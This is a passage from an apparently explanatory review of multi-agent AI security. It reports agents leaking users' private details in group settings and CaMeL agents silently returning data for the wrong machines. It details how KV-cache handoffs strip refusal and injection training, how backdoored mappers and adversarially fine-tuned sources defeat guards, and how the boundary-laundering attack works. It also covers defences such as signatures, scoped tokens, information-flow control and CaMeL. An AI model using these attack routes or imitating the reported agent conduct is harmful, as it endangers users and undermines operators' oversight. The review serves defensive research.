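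Gautam and colleagues cite a study by Manik and Wang in which 18.4% of posts contained action-inducing language, meaning language that encourages other agents to do something. That figure includes harmless suggestions, so it isn't a rate of attacks. Posts that Manik and Wang classed as potentially risky received significantly more replies reminding the poster of norms than neutral posts did.

Gautam and colleagues' search flagged 0.35% of posts as prompt injection. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) counted 15,915 attacks of all kinds in the first nine days, of which 3.7% were prompt injection and 31.9% social engineering. The two counts of prompt injection aren't comparable, because Gautam and colleagues include commands to programming interfaces, which Zhang and colleagues count separately. Both searches match patterns in the text, so they can count a post that quotes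 an injection to warn others, and they don't show how many attempts worked.

Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of replies to attack posts as defensive and 4.9% as compliant. In another 17.0%, agents discussed the post as a philosophical idea. The researchers also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones on average. That average is misleading because, by their figures, four posts with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000 would account for more than half of all the points attack posts received. Another post described a flaw in the site's voting system, so the scores may not reflect what agents preferred. The number of comments is probably a better guide, and attack posts got about twice as many as normal ones.

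Most of the interaction was shallow. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and no thread went deeper than four levels. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. These figures may exaggerate the shallowness, because a missing reply can make an exchange look one-sided, and the data come from the archive that Gautam and colleagues describe, which lacks many comments. In the full 78-day archive, only 23.8% of the posts listed as having comments have even one on record.

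Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying how the content of posts changed over time. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no lasting leaders emerged. The corrective replies may therefore have had little effect on the agents that received them. The contrast with the Hugging Face incident suggests that a large number of agents and a shared channel aren't enough for coordination. The agents in OpenAI's test had similar goals, results they could reuse and, in some cases, several days to work.

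It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's activity people directed. They can't post directly, but they can tell their agents what to post. Li and colleagues treat the site as having no human involvement. But Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and infer that people ran most agents interactively. The pattern could also come from agents that run by themselves on computers their owners switch on for work. In addition, 13.7% of agents showed signs of sharing an owner, such as numbered names or duplicate posts. In the largest such operation, 136 accounts posted the same text 2,411 times in total. One person with a script can do that, and it would look like coordination to anyone who counted each account as a separate agent.

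### Private information in group settings

Agents can also harm their users by following one another's example, without any joint plan. The previous sections described agents that told a single partner more than it needed to know. In *Got a Secret?*, presented in May 2026, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa tested whether being in a group makes agents reveal more.

Researchers built an imitation of Moltbook with 2,533 agents running on three OpenAI models. Each agent had the profile of an invented person, with about 97 details on topics such as health, money and employment. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies. The researchers counted a disclosure as a violation if an agent shared a sensitive detail where the context didn't justify it. In a separate test, they put agents running on seven models into a frozen copy of the site and added varying amounts of content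 that encouraged disclosure.

OpenAI's models had a violation rate of 45.3% in the social setting, compared with 19.95% on an earlier test with single prompts. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the rate, but it stayed above 37.8%. The comparison with the earlier test doesn't isolate the effect of social pressure, because an agent that writes many messages has more chances to reveal something. An agent with a 2% chance of revealing a particular detail in each message would reveal it within 30 messages about 45% of the time. A fairer control would have an agent write the same number of messages in a setting where no other agent disclosed anything.

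Priyanshu and colleagues also report that agents were more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so, though the figure is eight times as likely in their abstract and 5.1 times in their introduction. Either would be a large effect, but some of it may come from the topic. Any agent replying to a thread about illness has reason to mention medical details, whether or not the previous reply contained any, and violation rates differed about tenfold between communities. Researchers could separate the influence of the other agent from that of the topic by comparing replies to two threads that are identical except for one revealing reply.

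## Passing internal states instead of text

In a latent handoff, one model passes its internal state, usually a KV cache, to another instead of text. The second model can then continue without processing the same text again, which saves time and computing power. But people can't read a cache the way investigators could read the messages in the Hugging Face incident, and the second model's safety training may not work on text that another model read for it.

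### What a KV cache holds

The attention mechanism in each layer of a transformer has several parts called heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To decide what the current token $t$ should take from the text so far, the head compares its query with every token's key and averages the values accordingly:

$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

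Here $d$ is the length of a key. The key determines how much attention a token gets, and the value determines what it contributes.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The model can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. Filling the cache from the prompt is called prefill, which can take several seconds for a long prompt.

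The cache is far larger than the text. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, has 36 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and every key or value has 128 numbers. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes, while the token itself takes a few bytes. The cache also holds information about context. In the later layers, the numbers for "bank" depend on whether the text before it was about rivers or loans.

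### Agents that run the same model

If two agents run the same model, the second can load the first one's cache and continue as if it had read the text itself. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run one model with different instructions, and only the solver writes text. For the other three, in place of written reasoning, the software feeds the model's last-layer state back in as the next input, up to 80 times, and passes the resulting cache to the next agent.

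LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models or agents that exchanged text. It also produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast. The accuracy gain was uneven. On an easy science test, LatentMAS scored 2.2 points higher than the text version with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.3 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one, though both versions already scored above 96%.

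Zou and colleagues calculate that one latent step in the smaller model can express as much information as about 236 tokens of text. This theoretical capacity depends on an assumption about how models represent concepts, and the measured savings are much smaller. They also prove that receiving a cache has the same effect as receiving the same material as input, so any gain in accuracy must come from the latent reasoning and not from the handoff.

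Interlat sends last-layer states to the receiver, which then processes them, according to Brito and Baquero's *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026). These states are smaller than a full cache, which *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) identifies as the main source of communication overhead in systems like LatentMAS. In Brito and Baquero's tests, the caches came to about 279 megabytes per question.

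Models fine-tuned from the same base can often use each other's caches too, because their weights differ only slightly. Unrelated models can't, since they may differ in layer count and represent the same word with different numbers.

### Translating a cache for a different model

A handoff between different models takes three steps.

1. The source model reads the context and fills its own cache.
2. A mapper, a function that someone fitted beforehand, translates this cache into an estimate of the one the target model would have computed.
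3. The target model loads the translated cache, processes whatever remains of the prompt, which may be a single token, and writes the answer.

The target never reads the text that the source read.

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, showed that a mapper can be very simple. Theirs estimates each set of the target's keys as

$$\hat K = XW + b, \qquad W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

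where $X$ contains the source's keys from its most informative layers and $Y$ the target's own keys for the same text, both centred on their averages for the fit. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable. The mapper treats values in the same way. Models also rotate keys to mark each token's position, so the mapper removes the source's rotation first and applies the target's afterwards. Fitting it took 500 web texts and less than an hour and a half on one server.

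The table shows how much of the target's own accuracy remained when it answered from a translated cache.

| Source and target | Average of five tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 36.6% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 1.6% |

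Heo and colleagues' headline range of 73% to 98% covers only the first four pairs. Guessing also inflates the averages, because four of the five tests are multiple-choice and guessing earns 25% or 50% on them. In mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved at most 18.2% of the problems, and the smaller model would probably have done better alone.

The last row may be too pessimistic. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) traced that pair's failure to how the software handled the rotation. With the target's rotation applied correctly, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 73.6%, compared with 88.0% when the target read the problems itself.

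Translation was 2.7 to 25 times faster than prefill. The larger Qwen model took 7.0 seconds to read a 32,000-token text, while the mapper took 0.28 seconds. The user notices a smaller speedup because writing the answer takes as long as before. If writing takes ten seconds, the handoff shortens the job from 17 seconds to 10.3.

Repeated handoffs can seriously degrade performance. Baser and colleagues passed caches back and forth between two models, and after six handoffs every chain had lost between 28.0 and 92.4 points in mathematics. Heo and colleagues found only a slight decline over ten turns of conversation, but their test used short answers about a passage, which can hide the problem. In one of Baser and colleagues' Qwen chains, the mathematics score fell from about 91% to 8.0% after three handoffs, while the score on a multiple-choice test with one-token answers stayed at 71.2%.

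Other methods combine two caches. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) transforms one model's cache and fuses it with another's, and reports better results and greater efficiency than exchanging text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of two Qwen3 models without training an adapter, and the combination sometimes beat both models. This method requires the caches to have the same dimensions.

### Why safety training may not carry over

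The security argument against latent handoffs has four premises.

1. Whether a model refuses a harmful request, or ignores an instruction planted in a web page, depends on how it represents that text internally.
2. Safety training works largely by changing how a particular model forms this representation.
3. In a handoff, a different model forms the representation and a mapper translates it.
4. Developers fit mappers to ordinary text, not to preserve refusals.

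If all four are true, the target may answer requests it would have refused if it had read them itself.

Baser and colleagues support the first premise with earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal state, much like the steering vectors described above. Heo and colleagues' results show why the fourth premise matters. On one of the tests, how well a mapper reproduced the cache on average hardly predicted how much accuracy the target kept, because small errors in the parts that attention relies on do more harm than large errors elsewhere. A mapper could therefore reproduce the cache well on average and still lose what refusal depends on.

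The second premise is the most doubtful, because the target still generates the answer with its own weights, which safety training also changed. If most of the protection acted at that stage, it would still work after the handoff.

### A hardened model that didn't read the page

Baser and colleagues tested this with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to resist prompt injection. They gave it 208 tasks with accompanying material that contained a planted, harmless instruction to print a fixed word, and tried eight variants of the attack. When the model read the material itself, it obeyed the instruction in 0.4% of cases.

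They then had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model read the material and pass on its cache. The hardened model obeyed in 26.2% to 29.7% of cases with four mappers fitted on web text, and in 1.9% to 44.2% with four fitted on chat conversations. With the mapper that produced the 1.9% figure, the model often refused the whole task, so that figure doesn't show resistance. Llama 3.1 without the special training obeyed in 34.7% of cases when it read the material itself, so the hardened model had lost most of its protection with the web-text mappers.

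A control without a mapper gives the best evidence about the second premise. The ordinary Llama 3.1 read the material, and the hardened version, which shares its base, answered directly from that cache. The hardened model obeyed in 31.9% of cases, almost as often as the ordinary model working alone, and its general accuracy hardly changed. Translation errors can't explain this result, so the protection must lie mostly in how the hardened model reads. A shared base therefore doesn't make a handoff safe, even though it makes it easy.

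The injection test covered only one hardened model and one family. In a second set of tasks, with more varied planted instructions, the rate rose from 2.1% to between 6.7% and 20.1%. A mapper fitted for the hardened model might preserve more of its defence, but the control suggests it wouldn't restore most of it. The finding agrees with OMNI-LEAK, where the agent that first read the outside text mattered more than the agent in charge.

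### Jailbreaks through a handoff

The jailbreak tests were broader, covering three model families, four types of mapper and two kinds of text for fitting the mappers, or 24 settings in all. When the three target models read plain harmful requests themselves, they gave harmful answers between 18.8% and 30.0% of the time.

| Condition | Settings with a significant increase | Largest increase (points) |
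|---|---|---|
| Plain requests through a handoff | 13 of 24 | 24.6 |
| Known jailbreak wordings, at least one of ten | 21 of 24 | 69.2 |
| Repeated handoffs between two models | 16 of 24 | 38.8 |
| Source model with its refusals removed | 24 of 24 | 45.4 |

The first row shows that a handoff can weaken refusals without any attack, but it doesn't always do so. Four of the eight Llama mappers made the target significantly safer, although only two of these improvements persisted when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most probable token.

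General damage to the target probably doesn't explain the harmful answers. Mappers that reduced the target's accuracy more didn't cause correspondingly more harmful answers, and through the same mapper, a source without refusals produced 16 to 48 points more harmful answers than a normal one. An attacker with such a source could ask it directly, but the handoff gives access to a larger and more capable model. An operator who tested only the target's abilities would find little wrong.

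Baser and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the weights of both models and the mapper, and could optimise a request through all three. This attack's highest success rate was 92.5%, on a target where the usual attack, optimised on the target alone, reached 37.5%. The attack through all three did significantly better than the usual one in only 11 settings.

The mapper can also contain a backdoor. Baser and colleagues added poisoned examples to the data used to fit a Qwen mapper, and a trigger then raised the rate of harmful answers from 20.8% to between 38.3% and 49.2%. Without the trigger, the poisoned mapper gave harmful answers about 14% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the clean one, so an operator choosing by an ordinary safety test would pick the poisoned mapper.

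### A guard for translated caches

HandoffGuard, the defence that Baser and colleagues propose, makes a small correction to the translated cache before the target uses it. They trained it on caches from normal sources and from sources without refusals, so that the target would begin its reply as if it had read the prompt itself. The training also covered harmless prompts, which makes the guard less likely to cause the target to refuse everything. On long prompts, the guard adds 3.6% to 8.2% of the target's own prefill time, so most of the time saving remains.

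Against a source without refusals, the recommended version of the guard reduced harmful answers from 57.1% to 26.2% for Ministral, from 60.4% to 23.3% for Qwen and from 51.7% to 26.7% for Llama. These rates are at most 4.5 points above those of the targets alone. But Baser and colleagues used the same altered sources in training and testing, so the guard may do worse against others. The guard also reduced how often the model followed planted instructions from 29.6% to 10.0%, partly because the model refused the whole task more often.

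A stronger version of the guard cut harmful answers further but made the Llama model refuse 87.4% of harmless role-play requests. It also failed against an attacker who knew its weights and fine-tuned the source to get past it, which raised harmful answers to between 73.3% and 87.5%. The internal signal for refusal stayed at its normal level, but the source had learned to make the target open with words of agreement, and the target continued from there. The same fine-tuning without knowledge of the guard produced harmful answers about 9% to 12% of the time, so the defence depends on keeping its weights secret.

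### Altered caches and how to mark them

An attacker who can write to a cache doesn't need to use text. Brito and Baquero studied agents that each held part of the evidence for a question and sent a coordinator a short readable message along with their full cache. On 65 questions, 33.8% of the answers were exactly right, compared with 23.1% when the agents exchanged only text. The difference is seven questions, which Brito and Baquero acknowledge is weak evidence.

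They then altered the caches but left the readable messages plausible. An attack that kept the cached numbers at their usual size reduced exact answers from 32.3% to 7.7%. A checker that read the messages couldn't detect the change, and one that looked for unusually large numbers also missed it.

The proposed remedy is a keyed checksum that ties each cache to its sender, its session and the accompanying message. It accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, as expected of a checksum. Like a signature on a text message, it doesn't protect against harmful content produced by the sender itself.

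*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts the mark in the cache itself. Each agent uses a secret key to make tiny changes to the cache's numbers, and a verifier checks whether the expected pattern is still there. The method verified all 1,500 handoffs in the main test without a false alarm and had no significant effect on accuracy. In another test, it identified all 17 altered layers. Unlike a checksum of one file, the mark remains detectable after later agents have added to the cache, which helps to find the agent where a fault began.

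Beheshti and Xu say even a compromised agent couldn't forge a valid mark without the secret key. But in their design each agent receives its own key, so an attacker who took over an agent would probably have it. They concede elsewhere that checks at later handoffs only partly solve this problem. Both this study and Brito and Baquero's used agents that share a model, so neither tested its marks on caches that a mapper had rewritten.

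### Private content

A cache can reveal what its sender read. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct an agent's private input from the caches it shares, and changes each cache before the agent sends it to make this reconstruction harder. It is trained to minimise $L_{\text{task}} - \beta L_{\text{rec}}$, where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the agents' work, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's loss and $\beta$ sets the weight on privacy. The decoder is trained at the same time to minimise $L_{\text{rec}}$.

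In one test with four Qwen agents in a chain, the guard reduced the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 21.6%, while the helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. A 21.6% success rate is still high for medical or financial details, and a better decoder might recover more.

Translated caches leak as well. Baser and colleagues recovered 94.6% of the tokens from one mapper's output, including every private detail in 500 invented records. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so anyone with the public target model can look up which token they match. Even with the first layers withheld, deeper layers revealed 51% to 86% of tokens. Operators should therefore encrypt a cache as carefully as the text behind it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the cache, while LCGuard also limits what the receiving agent can learn.

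The same look-up might help an operator check what a source read, but only if no one has tampered with the cache. An attacker who can write any values into the cache could make the first layer match harmless text and put something else in the deeper layers. The look-up also wouldn't work on latent reasoning, which has no original text to recover.

### Efficiency, readability and commercial use

How much readability is lost in a handoff depends on what the handoff replaces. If a mapper passes on a document, the document still exists, and the operator can log and scan it before the source reads it. If agents reason in latent steps, there is no written record of that reasoning. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on such records to find out why agents had joined the attack. A short readable message beside the cache is a poor substitute for them, as Brito and Baquero's attack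 shows.

Passing internal states to save computation is easiest to justify when the operator controls both models and trusts the text. It is better to have the hardened model read outside material itself. An operator could still save some computation by passing internal states for the trusted beginning of a prompt and having the target read the untrusted rest, but none of these studies tests whether the target's defences would then hold.

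Cache transfer between copies of one model is already routine. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes using one group of machines to read prompts and another to write the answers as standard in large-scale services. LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) quotes Novita AI as saying that it stored more caches from earlier work and cut the average wait for the first token by 56%. vLLM (2026) describes a cache server for production use that can serve several models at once, though the models don't necessarily read one another's caches.

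These systems carry some of the same risks, since someone with access to the storage could read or alter a cache. Baser and colleagues also cite attacks in which one customer of a shared service infers another customer's prompt from response times, because the service responds faster when it already has a matching cache.

Handoffs between different models are at a much earlier stage. Baser and colleagues say companies are beginning to offer them as a hosted service, but the only example they cite is OneTriangle, in a post from November 2026. All the attacks on mappers described here took place in laboratories, on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

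## What it takes to trust another model's output

Before relying on another model's output, an operator needs to check who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether the sender is authorized to make its requests, and whether the content is true and safe. A measure that verifies one of these usually doesn't verify the others.

Suppose a company has an invoice agent, which reads suppliers' emails, and a payments agent. An attacker plants text in an email that gets the invoice agent to request a change to a supplier's bank account. The invoice agent signs the request, as it does all its messages. The valid signature shows that the request came from the invoice agent and that nobody changed it afterwards. But the invoice agent's job is to report amounts due, and it has no authority to change bank details. The payments agent will refuse the request if its software enforces that limit,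 but if the software checks only the signature, money meant for the supplier will go to the attacker.

A check on authority can also miss false messages. If the planted text had led the invoice agent to report a bill of $9,000 instead of $900, the agent would still have been acting within its role. Only a comparison with the original order would have shown that the amount was wrong.

### Identities and signatures

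A digital signature uses two keys, one that the sender keeps private and one that the sender publishes. To sign a message, the sender's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the message changes, and combines it with the private key. The receiver checks the result with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show when they signed it, so the message also needs a time or a unique number to prevent an attacker from copying an old payment order and sending it again.

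Version 1.0 of A2A, the protocol that connects agents, supports signatures on agent cards. Two programs can write the same card's entries in a different order, which would change the hash, so the software puts the card into a standard form before hashing it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies a key, which the receiver fetches from a published set.

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, notes that signing an agent's card is optional. Clients should verify a signature if there is one. Anyone can create a key pair and sign a card for a malicious agent, so clients also need a policy on whose signatures to accept, and on what to do when a signer withdraws a key. The signature covers only the card, so later messages need their own protection, such as an encrypted connection. If those messages pass through a forwarding server that could change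 them, the sender has to sign each one.

### Permissions for one task

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. When one agent delegates part of a task to another, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs. Many websites already use OAuth 2.0 to limit permissions. A service issues a token, a limited pass that a program presents with each request, so a calendar app can read a user's events without the user's password. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposes tokens that also state the task, its limits, the chain of agents that delegated it and any need for human approval.

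The permissions $P$ for a request should then be only those that everyone in the chain has and that the task needs:

$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent 1}} \cap \dots \cap P_{\text{agent }n} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

The last term provides much of the protection. In the lunch example, the user and the ordering agent were both allowed to buy lemon cakes, so only a token limited to 12 sandwiches would have stopped the order. In OMNI-LEAK, the user who asked about a colleague's department had the right to read the private table, but a token that allowed access only to the department would have blocked the leak.

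Someone has to set these limits before any agent reads outside text, which is hard if the request is vague. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that prompt injection succeeded much more often when users let the text determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do whatever an email says. A token for such a request has to permit a wide range of actions, which an attacker can also use.

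### Labels for untrusted data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and limits what it may influence. Software outside the model carries the labels along as the data moves and checks them before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then anything derived from both $x$ and $y$ has the readers

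$$R(x,y) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision rests on trusted data. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule limits the damage even when an injection succeeds. In OMNI-LEAK, for example, it would block sending the staff records to the attacker, whose address wouldn't be among the permitted readers.

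A model's output may depend on anything in its context window, so once an agent has read one web page, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced their rules on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, the number of real successful attacks fell from 152 to zero. But the share of office tasks the agent completed also fell, from 75.0% to 37.0%, and the share of banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

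The FIDES system keeps untrusted data out of the main model's context. The software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can have the contents emailed without reading them, or have a quarantined model, which has no tools, summarise them into another variable. If the main model needs to know something, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, it can request a yes-or-no answer. This gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, which is too little to carry an instruction to send a file. The attacker could still cause a wrong answer, for example about whether an invoice is genuine.

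With the rules in force, FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average across four kinds of work, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues report this 8-point gain as a main result. The ordinary agent completed 84% without any rules, so security still lowered completion by 34 points. A better model, OpenAI's o1, reduced this loss, raising the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

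The count of zero attacks also depends on which attacks Costa and colleagues counted. They left out actions that their rules allowed and attacks that changed a text without redirecting the agent, so an attacker could still falsify a summary.

### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) goes further with CaMeL, a system that sets the plan before any model reads outside text. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. A quarantined model handles the untrusted text. Planted text can change the value of a variable, but it can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use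 Computers Too* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds only if the quarantined model can't control which steps the program takes.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, and asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to also send the details to an outside address.

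1. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program that would get the details from a database agent, have a quarantined model summarise them, and ask a notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent fetched the details. They went into a variable, and neither its planning model nor the orchestrator's saw them.
3. The quarantined model wrote the summary, which carried the planted instruction along.
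4. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address.

Every agent followed its own rules, but text that was untrusted in one agent became a trusted request in the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if agents can use one tool's result in their next call, some request will allow boundary laundering in any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data.

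The proposed remedy splits each message into an instruction, which the next planning model reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the notification agent would read only the instruction to send the enclosed summary to Julie.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
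| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional performance loss from protecting the handoffs as modest, which is fair for the strongest models. But GPT-4.1 with full protection completed less than a third of the tasks it could do without any. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points with no measurable gain in security, because none of the 949 attacks succeeded against it even without CaMeL. That result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe, since the attacks were a fixed set and a determined attacker would try others. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement is most useful against attacks that no test includes.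 The performance loss also varies with the type of task, and GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points on a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

Most failures came from committing to a plan in advance. A CaMeL agent can only follow its program, so it can't take an extra step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. In some tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones, and the program continued as normal.

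### False values and vague requests

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still be able to change a value in it, such as an account number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against an agent using the CaMeL defense without rules on data. Adding normal rules to CaMeL lowered its rate only to 23.1%, while strict rules lowered it to zero.

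The strict rules also track indirect influence. Suppose a program pays one supplier if a web page contains the word "urgent" and another if it doesn't. The page's wording determines who gets paid, even though none of its text appears in the payment. The paper warns that complete rules are much harder to write for real settings than for a test. When Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the policy checks blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply. Without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models.

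In one task from the same reruns, the user gave authority away by telling the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that went through the file and called whichever tool each instruction needed, which again let the attacker control the agent's actions. CaMeL's developers regard a similar case as outside what the system is meant to prevent. Blocking it would mean disobeying the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an agent isolated from outside content will also ignore a genuine approval, which is one side of their impossibility argument.

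None of these measures shows whether a statement is true. Filters that look for injected instructions don't help much either when the attack is a plausible lie. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two such filters on 8,400 paired emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, and in half of the emails that clause falsely claimed authority. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. To catch such a claim, an agent needs a source that the attacker can't write to, such as the company's own record of approvals. Asking a second model is a weaker check, because models share many errors.

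### Fourteen attacks and four defences

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested several defences together on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 texts for each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and took the highest success rate among the three models. The baseline system's only protection was warnings in the agents' system prompts.

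They then added four defences. Agents signed their messages and attached a record of which agents had contributed. A filter checked the format, length and wording of everything each agent sent or received. Each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication. The table shows how often attacks succeeded for each route into the system.

| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Misleading the orchestrator |
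|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Overall, the success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The second figure doesn't match the table, whose last row averages about 3.2% over the 14 types. The reduction is large either way, and the table is good evidence for combining defences, since each defence left at least one route almost untouched.

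The result for signed messages is hard to explain. In one of the attacks on messages, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which it would sign correctly. Paul and Nandy say that injected text can't forge a signature, which is true, but this attack doesn't need a forged one. They also don't list signing as a protection against messages so long that they crowd out the receiver's instructions. That attack succeeded 28% of the time, so even if signing had completely stopped the other three types in this group, the average should have been 7%, not 2.8%. Perhaps the record of contributors stopped some of the attacks, or the test messages came from outside the system without a key.

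The attackers didn't adapt to the four defences, as far as the study describes. The researchers rewrote failed texts only to get past the warnings in the system prompts, and then fixed the set. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. Ma and colleagues tested a program that revised its attack texts after learning only whether each had worked. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini let 28.0% through after the revisions. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, only Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, did the same against revised attacks. Limits on tools should therefore hold up better than the boundary filters, but the 4.2% is best read as the rate for attackers who don't know about the defences.

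The study reports the added delay, about 225 milliseconds for a job with 15 messages, but not whether fewer tasks were completed. The boundary filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If each harmless message independently had that chance of being flagged, about 30% of 15-message jobs would have at least one flagged by mistake.

### Where weights and training data came from

A publisher can sign a model's weights by computing a hash of every file, listing the hashes and signing the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files are the ones the publisher released. The signature doesn't verify how the model was trained.

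A lineage record fills part of that gap by listing a model's base model, any adapters or merged models, its training data and its settings. If a model wrote any of the training data, the record should also state which teacher model wrote it, from which prompts, and how the data was filtered.

A model's lineage matters most when its outputs look clean. Suppose a developer has 25,000 lists of numbers and no filter finds anything wrong with them. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that such lists are much more likely to pass on the teacher's hidden preferences if the teacher and student share a base model. The developer can't tell from the lists whether they do, but can find out from a record of which base model the teacher came from.

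Records also help after someone discovers a fault. If a teacher turns out to have a backdoor, its developer can use the records to find every student it trained, and the students of those students. Without records, the developer would have to test every model that might be affected, and such tests are unreliable when the trigger is unknown.

A record of a student model's training should identify the teacher and include its system prompt and any changes to its internal state. A system prompt made the teacher in the owl experiment prefer owls, and a steering vector made the one in the chess experiment cheat, so a record that identified only their weights would have shown nothing unusual. The record should also say whether the student received text or probabilities. For on-policy distillation, it has to name the model that scored the student's answers.

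The reliability of a training record depends on the knowledge and honesty of whoever made it. A signature shows who made the record, but a company that copied a competitor's model has a strong incentive to leave that model out. Even an honest developer may not know which models wrote the web pages in a dataset. Repeating the training would test the record, but this is expensive, and small differences between computers can produce slightly different weights even when the record is accurate.

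Even a complete record cannot show that a model is safe, because it can establish that a student learned from a particular teacher but not that the teacher had no backdoor. Developers still need to test the finished model and, where relevant, apply the teacher-side defences and cache guards described earlier.

### Drafts and adopted standards

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models. Its Agentic Security Initiative covers agents. This guidance is voluntary, and it helps developers find risks more than it helps them prove to others that a system is secure.

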